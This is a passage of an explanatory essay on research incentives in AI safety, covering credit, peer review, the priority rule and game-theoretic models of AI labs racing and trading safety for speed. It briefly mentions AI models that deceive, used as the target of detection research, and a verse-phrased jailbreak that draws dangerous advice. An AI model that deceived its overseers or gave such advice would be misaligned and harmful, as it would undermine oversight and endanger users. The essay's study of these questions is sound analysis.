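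Let p be the chance that one researcher solves a problem worth z, and q the chance that two researchers solve it. The second researcher adds (q − p)z and receives qz/2. She receives more than she adds whenever two researchers are less than twice as likely to succeed as one, which is nearly always the case.

Hopenhayn and Squintani extend this to many researchers and many problems. A problem is hot if it offers a high expected return, which can be because it is easy or because it is important. In one rough calculation, the best division of researchers across problems produces up to about 20% more value than competition does. The losses can be far larger once researchers move from problem to problem. Everyone working on a problem has to retool when somebody solves it, and nobody takes into account that a good problem left for next year would still be worth solving. Researchers crowd into hot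 problems because nobody owns the problems, and patents don't fix this because they only give rights over solutions.

Credit also fails to match value because researchers keep only part of the benefit of their work, a problem Hopenhayn and Squintani deliberately leave out. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, find that firms race towards easy projects of lower value and, when they attempt hard ones, prefer those where they can keep more of the benefit. An academic's share of the benefit is mostly citations and reputation. If she spends a year establishing that a safety test is still sound, companies and the public may gain a great deal, but she adds only one paper to her record.

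More money does not necessarily help. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) argues that a more lucrative field attracts more competitors, who then shift towards quicker but less promising projects. The paper studies drug research during the Covid-19 pandemic and estimates that a planner acting for society would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines. By the same logic, a surge of funding for AI safety could increase the total amount of work and still leave too few people working on the slow questions.

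The crowding models probably overstate the waste, though, because they assign no value to a second solution. Two teams that build deception detectors independently can reveal each other's errors, and in AI safety that may be worth more than the 10 points in the example.

### When authors and reviewers slip together

Reviewers could in principle stop much of this by rejecting careless or trivial papers, but they are busy too, and they get busier as papers become easier to produce. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) models researchers and reviewers as players in a game.

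Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers are likely to accept, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which means judging a paper by cheap signs of merit such as polish, a familiar format or an AI system's score. Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that use proxies. Then:

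- an author's extra payoff from acceptance-oriented research is α + βy
- a reviewer's extra payoff from proxy assessment is γ + κx

The first term in each line is the payoff when everyone on the other side behaves well, and the second is the effect of the other side's bad habits. β is positive if proxy reviewing improves the prospects of acceptance-oriented papers relative to exploratory ones. κ is positive if acceptance-oriented papers add to reviewers' workload. That workload is already heavy at conferences like ICLR, which had 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. On each side, people gradually move to whichever choice has the higher payoff.

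With α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.5, acceptance-oriented research is advantageous when −0.2 + 0.5y is above zero, meaning that more than 40% of reviews use proxies. Proxy assessment is advantageous when −0.3 + 0.5x is above zero, meaning that more than 60% of authors are acceptance-oriented.

| Acceptance-oriented authors | Proxy reviews | Author's extra payoff | Reviewer's extra payoff | What happens |
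|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | −0.05 | −0.05 | Both shares fall towards zero |
| 70% | 50% | +0.05 | +0.05 | Both shares rise towards 100% |
| 70% | 30% | −0.05 | +0.05 | It depends on which side adapts faster |

The same rules can produce two stable outcomes. In one, authors explore and reviewers read carefully, while in the other, authors write for reviewers who skim. Nobody can escape the second outcome alone, because exploratory papers do badly with reviewers who skim, and reviewing carefully takes much more work.

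If the conference audits its reviewers and penalises those who have plainly not checked the paper, the penalty lowers γ in Liu and colleagues' equations, as would a reward for careful reviewing. If γ falls to −0.6, the reviewer's extra payoff from skimming is −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1 even when every author is acceptance-oriented. The bad outcome is then no longer stable, because skimming dies out and authors go back to exploring once fewer than 40% of reviewers skim. The threshold is γ = −0.5, so an audit that only lowered γ to −0.4 would leave a conference stuck if it was already in the bad outcome. A strong audit can be temporary, because the good outcome sustains itself once the shares of skimming reviewers and acceptance-oriented authors are safely below their thresholds.

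Liu and colleagues use "audit" for a different policy, in which the organisers pay for careful assessment of a fixed share of submissions and base their decisions on those papers on that assessment. The share has to exceed 1 + α/β, which is 60% with these numbers, so any large conference would have to pay for a lot of careful reading.

A stable outcome can be bad for a field without anything looking wrong. In Liu and colleagues' main illustration, authors have 65% of their papers accepted in both outcomes, but the accepted work is worth 40% less in the one where reviewers skim. This result assumes that an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, the outcome with skimming reviewers would be better for science.

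In one of their variations, careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones. An acceptance is worth 1, and producing a paper subtracts 0.2 if it is exploratory and 0.1 if it is acceptance-oriented. An exploratory paper therefore returns 0.45 on average, compared with 0.35 for an acceptance-oriented one. But an author who can write two acceptance-oriented papers in the time an exploratory one takes gets 0.70, so authors drift away from exploratory work even at a conference where every reviewer is careful.

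All these inputs, including those in the worked example, are illustrative. No one has measured α, β, γ or κ at a real conference, and Liu and colleagues present the game as a warning about how a decline could sustain itself, without forecasting one at any particular conference. Its main premise, that low-effort papers and hurried reviews encourage each other, could also be wrong. If acceptance-oriented papers were easier to check than exploratory ones, κ could be zero or negative and the trap would disappear.

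### How much does it help that researchers care about truth?

Most scientists want to find out what is true, as Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge. Many people also go into AI safety because they worry about the harm AI could do, which should make them care about getting the answer right. How much these motives protect the work depends on how counting papers damages it.

The researcher with a bonus of $3 an hour stopped checking completely because she did not mind which task she did. Suppose instead that she values checking for its own sake, and would give up $12 to spend her first hour each week on it instead of writing. The amount she would give up for each further hour falls steadily, reaching zero at 12 hours. With no bonus she checks for 12 hours, as before. A bonus of $3 reduces that to 9 hours, $6 reduces it to 6, and $12 stops her checking altogether. Because she values checking,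 she does less of it as the bonus rises instead of stopping at once, so the size of the reward matters. One more paper means little to a professor with a permanent post, but it may decide whether a doctoral student gets a job.

When many researchers crowd onto an important problem, someone who wants to solve it herself will still join them, but someone who wants it solved by anybody has a reason to work on something else. In the example, joining the quick problem gains the second researcher 5 points of credit and reduces the benefit to society by 20 points. She will take the slow problem if she values a point of benefit to society at more than a quarter of a point of her own credit, which doesn't seem much to ask. But if the quick problem is fashionable and brings twice the credit, she gains 40 points by joining, and she will take the slow problem only if she values a point of benefit to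 society at more than two points of her own credit.

Liu and colleagues include a reviewer's own interest in accuracy in γ. In the worked example, skimming is worth at most 0.2 to a reviewer, so the bad outcome disappears if reviewers' interest in accuracy rises by more than 0.2 from the level the example assumes. Authors' interest would need to rise by 0.3. A change in either group would be enough, because the other would follow. Smaller increases still help, and an extra 0.1 among reviewers raises the share of acceptance-oriented authors they can withstand from 60% to 80%.

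Selection is different, because the simulated researchers already have good intentions. A lab that cares more works more slowly and so leaves fewer successors. Good motives can protect the field only if the people who hire and fund researchers favour careful work, and ignoring bad papers would not be enough. If a hiring committee could identify every false finding in the simulation and gave it no credit, the least careful lab would still beat the most careful one by 8 true findings to 5. Adding a small penalty would change the ranking, provided the committee knew which papers were false. If it deducted a little over a tenth of a paper's credit for each false finding, the lab with effort 75 would come out ahead of the other two in the table.

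## The case that competition for credit mostly serves science, safety research included

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) argued that a field of researchers who want fame can serve science at least as well as a field of researchers who care about truth, even when each person would serve it better by caring about truth. He and others who defend competition for credit accept that it sometimes causes haste, but they think critics overlook what science would lose without it.

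### Publishing and working hard

Researchers have to publish a result to get credit for it, and this matters most when somebody else would prefer to keep the result quiet. Suppose a doctoral student finds that a popular AI model gives dangerous advice if the question is written in verse. The company that sells the model might have fixed the flaw without telling anyone. The student gets no credit until she publishes, and much less if someone else publishes first, so she has a reason to publish quickly, and other companies soon learn to test their own models for the flaw. Publishing even two weeks sooner matters to the public, because people are using the model in the meantime.

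Credit can also encourage scientists to share results before a project is finished. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, uses game theory to argue that scientists who want only credit will in many cases share their results widely and voluntarily. The philosopher Michael Strevens is less hopeful. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), he calls the priority rule "a powerful disincentive" to sharing among rivals with the same goal, even though they would reach it sooner by sharing. Rivals will probably share a partial result only if it earns credit of its own.

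Competition also gets people to work harder, which the models of haste leave out. A team that works longer days could do the same work in fewer months.

### How the desire for credit spreads researchers out

In Kitcher's fable, a country's chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. X-ray crystallography is more likely to reveal it than guessing with toy models, so every chemist sensibly chooses crystallography. The method fails, and nobody has tried the models. The chemists in a neighbouring country only want the prize for finding the structure. Once crystallography gets crowded, each of them has little chance of winning with it, so some switch to models.

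Stubbornness has sometimes helped science. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Kitcher thinks it was good for geology that a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway.

In an invented example, ten researchers each choose between two equally valuable AI safety results, a way to detect deception in AI models and a way to remove it. A group of n people succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − 0.7ⁿ) if they work on detection and 0.5(1 − 0.7ⁿ) if they work on removal. Each member of a successful group has an equal chance of getting the credit, so a researcher's expected credit is her group's chance of success divided by its size.

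| On detection | On removal | Expected successes | Expected credit, detection | Expected credit, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.087 | 0.150 for anyone who moves there alone |
| 8 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.106 | 0.128 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.118 | 0.110 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.17 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.16 | 0.150 | 0.083 |

Six and four is the best division. Kitcher's formula for the best number on the likelier project gives nearly the same answer:

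n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

N is the number of researchers, p₁ (0.9) and p₂ (0.5) are the highest chances of success that any number of people could reach, and k (about 0.36) measures how quickly extra people help. Here n comes to 5.8.

Researchers who want credit settle with seven on detection and three on removal. Moving from detection to removal would lower a researcher's expected credit from 0.118 to 0.095, and moving the other way would lower it from 0.110 to 0.106. If six worked on detection and four on removal, someone on removal would gain by switching.

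Competition therefore produces an expected number of successes less than 2% below that of the best division, and about a third above what would result if everyone chose the likelier result. One person too many still works on detection, which is the kind of crowding Hopenhayn and Squintani describe. Hopenhayn and Squintani compare competition with an ideal planner, while Kitcher compares it with high-minded scientists who ignore what their colleagues do.

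That second comparison may be unfair to people in AI safety. A researcher who works where she would add most, given everyone else's choices, would help reach six and four without a prize. Kitcher grants this, but considers her approach a more altruistic ideal than the usual one of following the best evidence.

### Why the winner should take everything

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) tries to explain why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever finishes first. He argues that this priority rule suits cases where a second success adds little. If two groups are after the same result, society gains most from the slower group's work when the faster one fails. More people should then work on the approach more likely to succeed, and rewarding only the winner draws them there.

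To fit the example to this case, suppose both groups are trying to build the same detector by different methods, with the same chances as before. Assume also that one method's success tells us nothing about the other's, and that if both succeed, either is equally likely to come first. The best division is now eight and two, which gives an 88.7% chance of at least one success. Putting all ten on the likelier method gives 87.5%, so dividing the work hardly matters. The priority rule doesn't achieve even this small gain, because a researcher who moved alone to the other method would have an 8.5% chance of the credit, against 8.7% if she stayed, so everyone stays. In Kitcher's fable the two methods cannot both work, which makes dividing the labour more valuable.

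These models also depend on conditions that may not hold in AI safety, such as a single researcher being able to make progress alone. If progress on removing deception needed at least three people, a researcher who moved there alone would earn nothing, so all ten would stay on detection. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group. Three people who moved together would each expect 0.110 instead of 0.087.

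Another assumption is that researchers know what the others are working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, and limited how far away each could see colleagues' choices. With a range of about 24 units, each scientist could see everyone. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, and below 7 units none chose the harder one, because scientists who saw few colleagues overestimated how much they would add to the easier project. Disagreement about the projects' difficulty did less damage, putting between 1% and 12% of scientists on the wrong project in the runs with 500 scientists.

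Kitcher argued that researchers need only a rough sense of which methods are overcrowded. AI safety is a small enough field that many researchers have that sense of the work at universities. They know much less about unpublished work inside companies, and preprints show only what others have already finished.

The benefit of competition also depends on credit matching the value of the work. Suppose colleagues give half as much credit for removing deception as for detecting it, although both are equally useful. The first person to move from detection to removal would then expect 0.075 instead of 0.150, which is less than the 0.087 she gets by staying, so nobody moves and the benefit is lost. In this example, that happens whenever removal gets less than about 58% of the credit that detection does. This defence of competition therefore depends heavily on how much credit safety work actually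 gets, in citations and jobs.

### Why rivals might keep quality high

The economist Max Albert (2011), in *Methodology and Scientific Competition*, starts by observing that research in open science is, on average, very good. Part of the explanation is that researchers advance by publishing good work. But good work is whatever other researchers in the field consider good, so Albert also has to explain why competitors agree on a standard.

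Albert compares science to a beauty contest in which judges win by choosing the face that the other judges will choose. A researcher wants later researchers to build on her results, so she uses methods that she expects them to accept. They choose their own methods in the same way, thinking of the researchers who will follow them. In *Economic Approaches to Understanding Scientific Norms* (2012), Strevens calls Albert's explanation and his own "profoundly different", although they draw on similar formal methods. Strevens's explanation appeals to what society gains from the priority rule, whereas Albert's requires only that researchers want others to use their work.

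Albert's argument better explains why researchers share a standard than why that standard is high. The decades of underpowered studies that Smaldino and McElreath describe suggest that a field can also agree on a poor one. In *The value of credit in science* (University of Groningen, *Open access publication in the spotlight*, 2026), the philosopher Thijs Ringelberg argues that credit works only through the norms a scientific community already shares. If so, competition will make AI safety researchers careful about whatever their colleagues check, and perhaps about little else.

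Rivals have a motive to check each other's work. If a team tested its detector on only one company's models, a competing team could publish a paper showing that it fails on another company's. The original team, knowing this, has a reason to run that test first.

### When it helps to publish flawed work

Defenders of speed can even argue that a flawed paper is often worth having, provided others can correct it with little effort. This argument depends heavily on how quickly they find the flaw.

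Suppose the detector team can publish now, with a 60% chance that the detector works, or do four more months of checks and raise that to 90%. A working detector is worth 10 points a month to its users. A faulty one that people trust does 15 points of harm a month, so every month before somebody finds and repairs the fault costs 25 points compared with having a working one. If that takes t months, the expected losses are:

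- publishing now: 0.4 × 25 × t = 10t
- waiting: 4 × 10 + 0.1 × 25 × t = 40 + 2.5t

| Time for others to find and repair a fault | Loss if the team publishes now | Loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 42.5 |
| 5 months | 50 | 52.5 |
| 12 months | 120 | 70 |

Publishing now is better if others repair faults within about 5.3 months. This calculation leaves out the work of the repair, which is far greater for a protein structure than for a detector with public code.

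### Whether anyone corrects the errors

The defence so far relies on somebody noticing mistakes. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that Strevens's argument tacitly assumes this. The first discovery can make later ones redundant only if it is true, but the priority rule rewards a discovery before anyone knows whether it is. Reviewers can judge whether a study's methods look sound, but they don't repeat the study.

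Researchers often don't repeat published studies. Romero cites surveys in which direct replications make up less than 1% of published work in the social sciences. When scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark papers on cancer, they confirmed only 11%. The papers they couldn't confirm had been cited about as often as the ones they could.

Researchers may get little reward for testing even a striking claim. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments in which students seemed to remember words better if they practised them after the test. Three laboratories repeated one of the experiments and did not find the effect. The journal that had published Bem's paper rejected theirs because it did not accept direct replications. It later published a different failed replication, along with an analysis of many other attempts. In *The Division of Replication Labor*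 (2022), Romero concludes that fields with this problem need a separate system to reward people for confirming results.

False claims may be easier to disprove in AI safety than in psychology. A failed psychology experiment is usually inconclusive, because the effect might be real but too small for the study to detect. But one clear failure is enough to disprove a claim that a safeguard always works, and other people can often reproduce that failure in minutes. Rivals with access to the model should therefore be fairly good at exposing false claims that a safeguard is reliable. They have less reason to spend months confirming a claim they expect to be true, so an error that nobody suspects can survive for a long time.

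### Why credit-seekers may still publish too soon

Heesen agrees with much of the philosophers' case for credit, but not on the question of when to publish. Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, describes a scientist who chooses p, the probability that her result will hold up, and works until she is that confident. The higher p is, the fewer studies she finishes per year, a number written λ(p). Journals accept accurate results with probability β and erroneous ones with probability α. Her expected credit per year is

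C(p) = λ(p) × [βp·cₐ + α(1 − p)·cₑ]

where cₐ and cₑ are the credit for a published accurate result and a published error. The value of her work to society has the same form, with vₐ and vₑ in place of cₐ and cₑ.

Heesen assumes that accurate results earn credit in proportion to their value, while errors earn more credit than they are worth. He proves that the level of accuracy that earns a researcher the most credit is never higher than the level that is best for society, and is lower except in special cases. The model includes no rivals. Researchers rush because some errors get past reviewers and still earn credit, so they can earn more credit by writing more papers and seeing which ones journals accept.

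The argument that errors are easy to correct challenges Heesen's assumption about vₑ. An example using Heesen's illustrative curve, λ(p) = 1 − p², shows how much depends on that assumption. It assumes that journals accept 60% of accurate results and 30% of errors, that an accurate result is worth 1 both to its author and to society, and that a published error earns its author 0.5.

| Value of a published error to society | Best p for society | p that earns most credit |
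|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 65% | 48% |
| 0 | 58% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 48% |

If errors mislead people, researchers publish sooner than is best for society. If others can easily turn a flawed paper into something useful, this problem disappears, and researchers may even be too careful. It is never best for society that researchers wait until they are certain of a result, because they would never finish.

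Heesen thinks that errors do harm more often than they help. His updated version of the argument, *Expediting the Flow of Knowledge Versus Rushing into Print* (2025), uses cold fusion as its example. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other scientists corrected the error quickly, but laboratories around the world had dropped other work to try the experiment, and most of them found nothing.

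Defenders of credit have several replies:

- Authors may suffer for their errors. If a published error cost its author 0.5 instead of earning 0.5, she would choose 65% in the example. But Heesen points to studies in which other scientists went on citing refuted papers, and even retracted ones, as if they were sound.
- Scientists have other motives. Heesen accepts this, but says it would be a surprising coincidence if those motives exactly cancelled the incentive to rush. Defenders don't need them to cancel it exactly, because the theorem gives the direction of the distortion and not its size. A small loss of reliability could be a fair price for more effort, quicker disclosure and a better spread of researchers.
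- Reviewers could catch more errors. The gap vanishes in the model if they catch all of them, but stricter reviewers would probably also reject more good papers.

In AI safety, the harm an error does probably depends on what the paper claims. If a team wrongly reports that a model has a dangerous flaw, the company and other researchers will try to reproduce it and may settle the matter within days. A mistaken report that a safeguard works may lead companies to rely on it, and nobody may check it again until something goes wrong. The case for quick publication is therefore much stronger for papers that report flaws than for papers that report working safeguards.

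## The case that the commercial race matters more than academic credit

The main reason to think that the commercial race matters more than academic credit is that many people may be using a dangerous AI model the same day a company releases it, whereas other researchers may find flaws in a paper before anyone relies on it.

Economists and AI researchers have built several models of the race between developers. None includes academic credit, so the models can't show whether commercial pressure is stronger, but they do show how strong it could be and what might remove it. A scientist who rushes mainly makes her own paper worse, while an AI developer that rushes may endanger everyone, including its rivals. This shared danger gives developers a reason for restraint that racing scientists lack, though how much it helps varies between the models.

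### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

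A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, losing the race is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

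s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. More teams make the race more dangerous, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won. A higher µ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and risk-taking matters less.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the less capable it is. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader limits its safety level to its lead divided by e. This table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

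| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Both patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team rarely beats several others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when µ and e are both low.

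These teams calculate perfectly, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that its human participants also turned to unsafe development when they were losing.

### When it is dangerous to know how close a rival is

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, and state 1 wins with probability

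exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m measures how decisive a small lead in k is. If state 1 leads by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1 and 99% of the time when m is 50.

States that learn they are far apart from their rivals may compete less, while those that learn they are close may cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise, the drop in competition has the larger effect. They give the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail.

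When an AI company publishes impressive test scores, the effect on its rivals' caution depends on how much they think a small lead is worth.

### Racing towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

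They also find that the expected value to a company of building AGI changes from positive to negative once the number of companies exceeds a critical level, but companies race anyway.

An invented example shows why a company might stay in a race that even the winner should expect to lose from. Four equal companies are racing, and there is a 40% chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe. Safe AGI earns the winner 100, but in a catastrophe every company loses 200, including any that dropped out. The winner can expect 60 − 80 = −20. A company that drops out while the other three carry on with the same risk can expect −80. If it stays in, it has a one-in-four chance of winning and can expect 15 − 80 = −65. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that in this position companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

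Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above a critical number of companies it makes AGI more dangerous. The researchers also find that if one company can credibly commit to being cautious, its rivals should slow down too.

### How much faster do competing labs go?

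Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race with illustrative numbers. Three labs try to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It always uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

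More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge accumulates each month and reduces the danger. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each stage. Gan measures danger by the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. The hazard summed over the whole period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three would have earned.

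Each lab tries to maximise

exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (B + Π × p)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second is the discount for waiting T months at a monthly rate of r. B is what the lab is worth even if it loses the race, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. Each month of lead multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ), where κ is the contest sensitivity.

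One more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by an amount that Gan calls the value of a month. In the baseline this value is higher the faster the labs are going, so they slow down until it no longer exceeds the cost of delay. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab, the cost is only r, or 0.25% a month, since no lab loses ground to another. For N competing labs it is

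N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn. A lab that speeds up endangers all three labs' earnings but counts only its own, a third of the total. That is why r is multiplied by N, which gives 0.75%. The prize adds another 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Competing labs therefore refuse a month's delay unless it removes about 33 times as much hazard as a common rule would require.

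| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs compete for the prize and ignore rivals' losses | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Labs compete for the prize but count the danger they add in full | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize, but labs ignore rivals' losses | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

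The common rule almost stops capability research at first, but the labs still finish because their computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, it could reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47% at best. Gan chose the common rule that maximizes the labs' joint earnings, without counting harm to the public. One lab slowing down alone would achieve much less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed.

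### How much of the difference the prize explains

Gan removes the two causes of haste one at a time: the prize for speed, and labs' failure to fully count the danger they add. Removing the prize first reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. That is 63 percentage points, or 91% of the 69-point reduction that a common rule would achieve. But if labs first start fully counting the danger they add, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the reduction.

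The order of the causes matters because their effects multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives every private gain from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

How much of the gap the prize explains also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the prize explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, an average of 44%. At that level of risk, labs' disregard for each other's losses explains more of the gap.

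None of this tests whether labs really race. Gan assumed that competing labs would devote half their computing power to capability research and finish in 18 months, figures that fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ, which sets how much a lead improves a lab's chance of winning, so that devoting half would be each lab's best decision. The resulting value, 0.075, means that a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time. If κ were half as large, labs would devote only 8% of their computing power to capability research and take 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe.

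If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because labs would go even faster than assumed with no prize at all. In the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites, the median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, although the questions were not specifically about a full-speed race. If the danger is that low, impatience and indifference to rivals' losses are enough to make labs rush in this model.

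Labs in Gan's model become dangerous by reaching powerful AI before safety research has had time to catch up, even though they never cut their safety budgets.

The commercial race could limit the benefit of academic work. Suppose better research methods make safety research 25% more productive. If labs kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. If they instead raised the share of their spending that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, the chance would fall only to 66%, and the race would cancel about a quarter of the benefit.

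### What would happen if labs published everything

Scientists win a priority race by publishing. In Gan's model, the commercial race would end if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities.

If the three labs shared all their findings, they would always be equally advanced, so no lab could improve its chance of the prize by working faster. Secrecy also lets a lab that speeds up get the whole benefit of finishing sooner while bearing only a third of the danger it adds. With sharing, its extra work would bring the common finishing date forward by only a third as much. Each lab would then give the danger its full weight against the benefit, as it would under a common rule, and average spending on capability research would fall to 0.06%.

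This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model learn only how capable their rivals are, not how to match them. Similarly, a company that publishes its test scores but not its methods gives rivals a reason to hurry without helping them catch up.

Gan expects real publication to fall short of the ideal. Delays and secret research would restore part of the race. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would also see the published findings. A lab that published alone would probably just give away its lead. Still, if companies gave in to researchers who want to publish, the desire for academic credit could slow the commercial race a little.

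### When shared danger makes rivals stop

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe that would ruin every company has no effect on the race. The catastrophe would hit a company whether it led or followed, so the risk is the same either way and does not affect its decision about when to release.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh disagree in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), because one company's restraint may lead another to hold back, which changes the risk. In their model, two companies develop AI at full speed until each chooses to stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. While the danger is low compared with the profit from further progress, each company continues whatever its rival does. Once the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other will.

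If two competing companies can each see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point. A company that reaches it can stop, knowing that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. In one illustration, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.3, and taking business from an equally advanced rival adds 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The companies stop by the time the hazard reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 units of time. If they weren't competing for market share, they would stop at a hazard of 0.3, after about one unit.

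This restraint can fail if companies are slow to find out that a rival has stopped, or if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop. In either case, both may race until disaster is certain. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again. In the model, the level of capability that people know how to make safe rises steadily, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is above that level.

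Suppose a company racing at full speed adds 20% a year to its own profits and takes 10% a year from its rival's. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI can, and that the hazard is constant whenever the leader is above the safe level. If both companies race, each company's profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep to the safe level, known as pacing, each company's profits grow by 5% a year.

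| Hazard above the safe level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | The companies cannot keep up pacing, because either would gain by racing |
| Between 5% and 10% | Either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Pacing can last, and permanent racing cannot |

Racing together adds five percentage points of growth, so it isn't worth a hazard of more than 5%. But a company that slows down while a rival races loses ten points of growth, because it gives up half its own progress. A leading company therefore slows down only when the hazard is above 10%. Even then, companies that start far above the safe level may keep racing because waiting would take too long.

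Better safety research helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If safety knowledge advanced three-quarters as fast as AI can, the thresholds would fall to 2.5% and 5%, because a company could grow almost as fast by pacing as by racing. In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by going faster. But Gan's labs choose their speed once and cannot react to each other, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies can reward restraint and punish a rival that abandons it.

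Secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies see only the AI systems their rivals release, one of them can build up a lead in private. Pacing can then fail in the middle range of hazard if the delay between building a system and releasing it is too long. In these models, visible progress mostly makes a race safer, because companies can respond to what they see. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn about their rivals but choose their level of safety only once.

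### Commercial reasons to be careful

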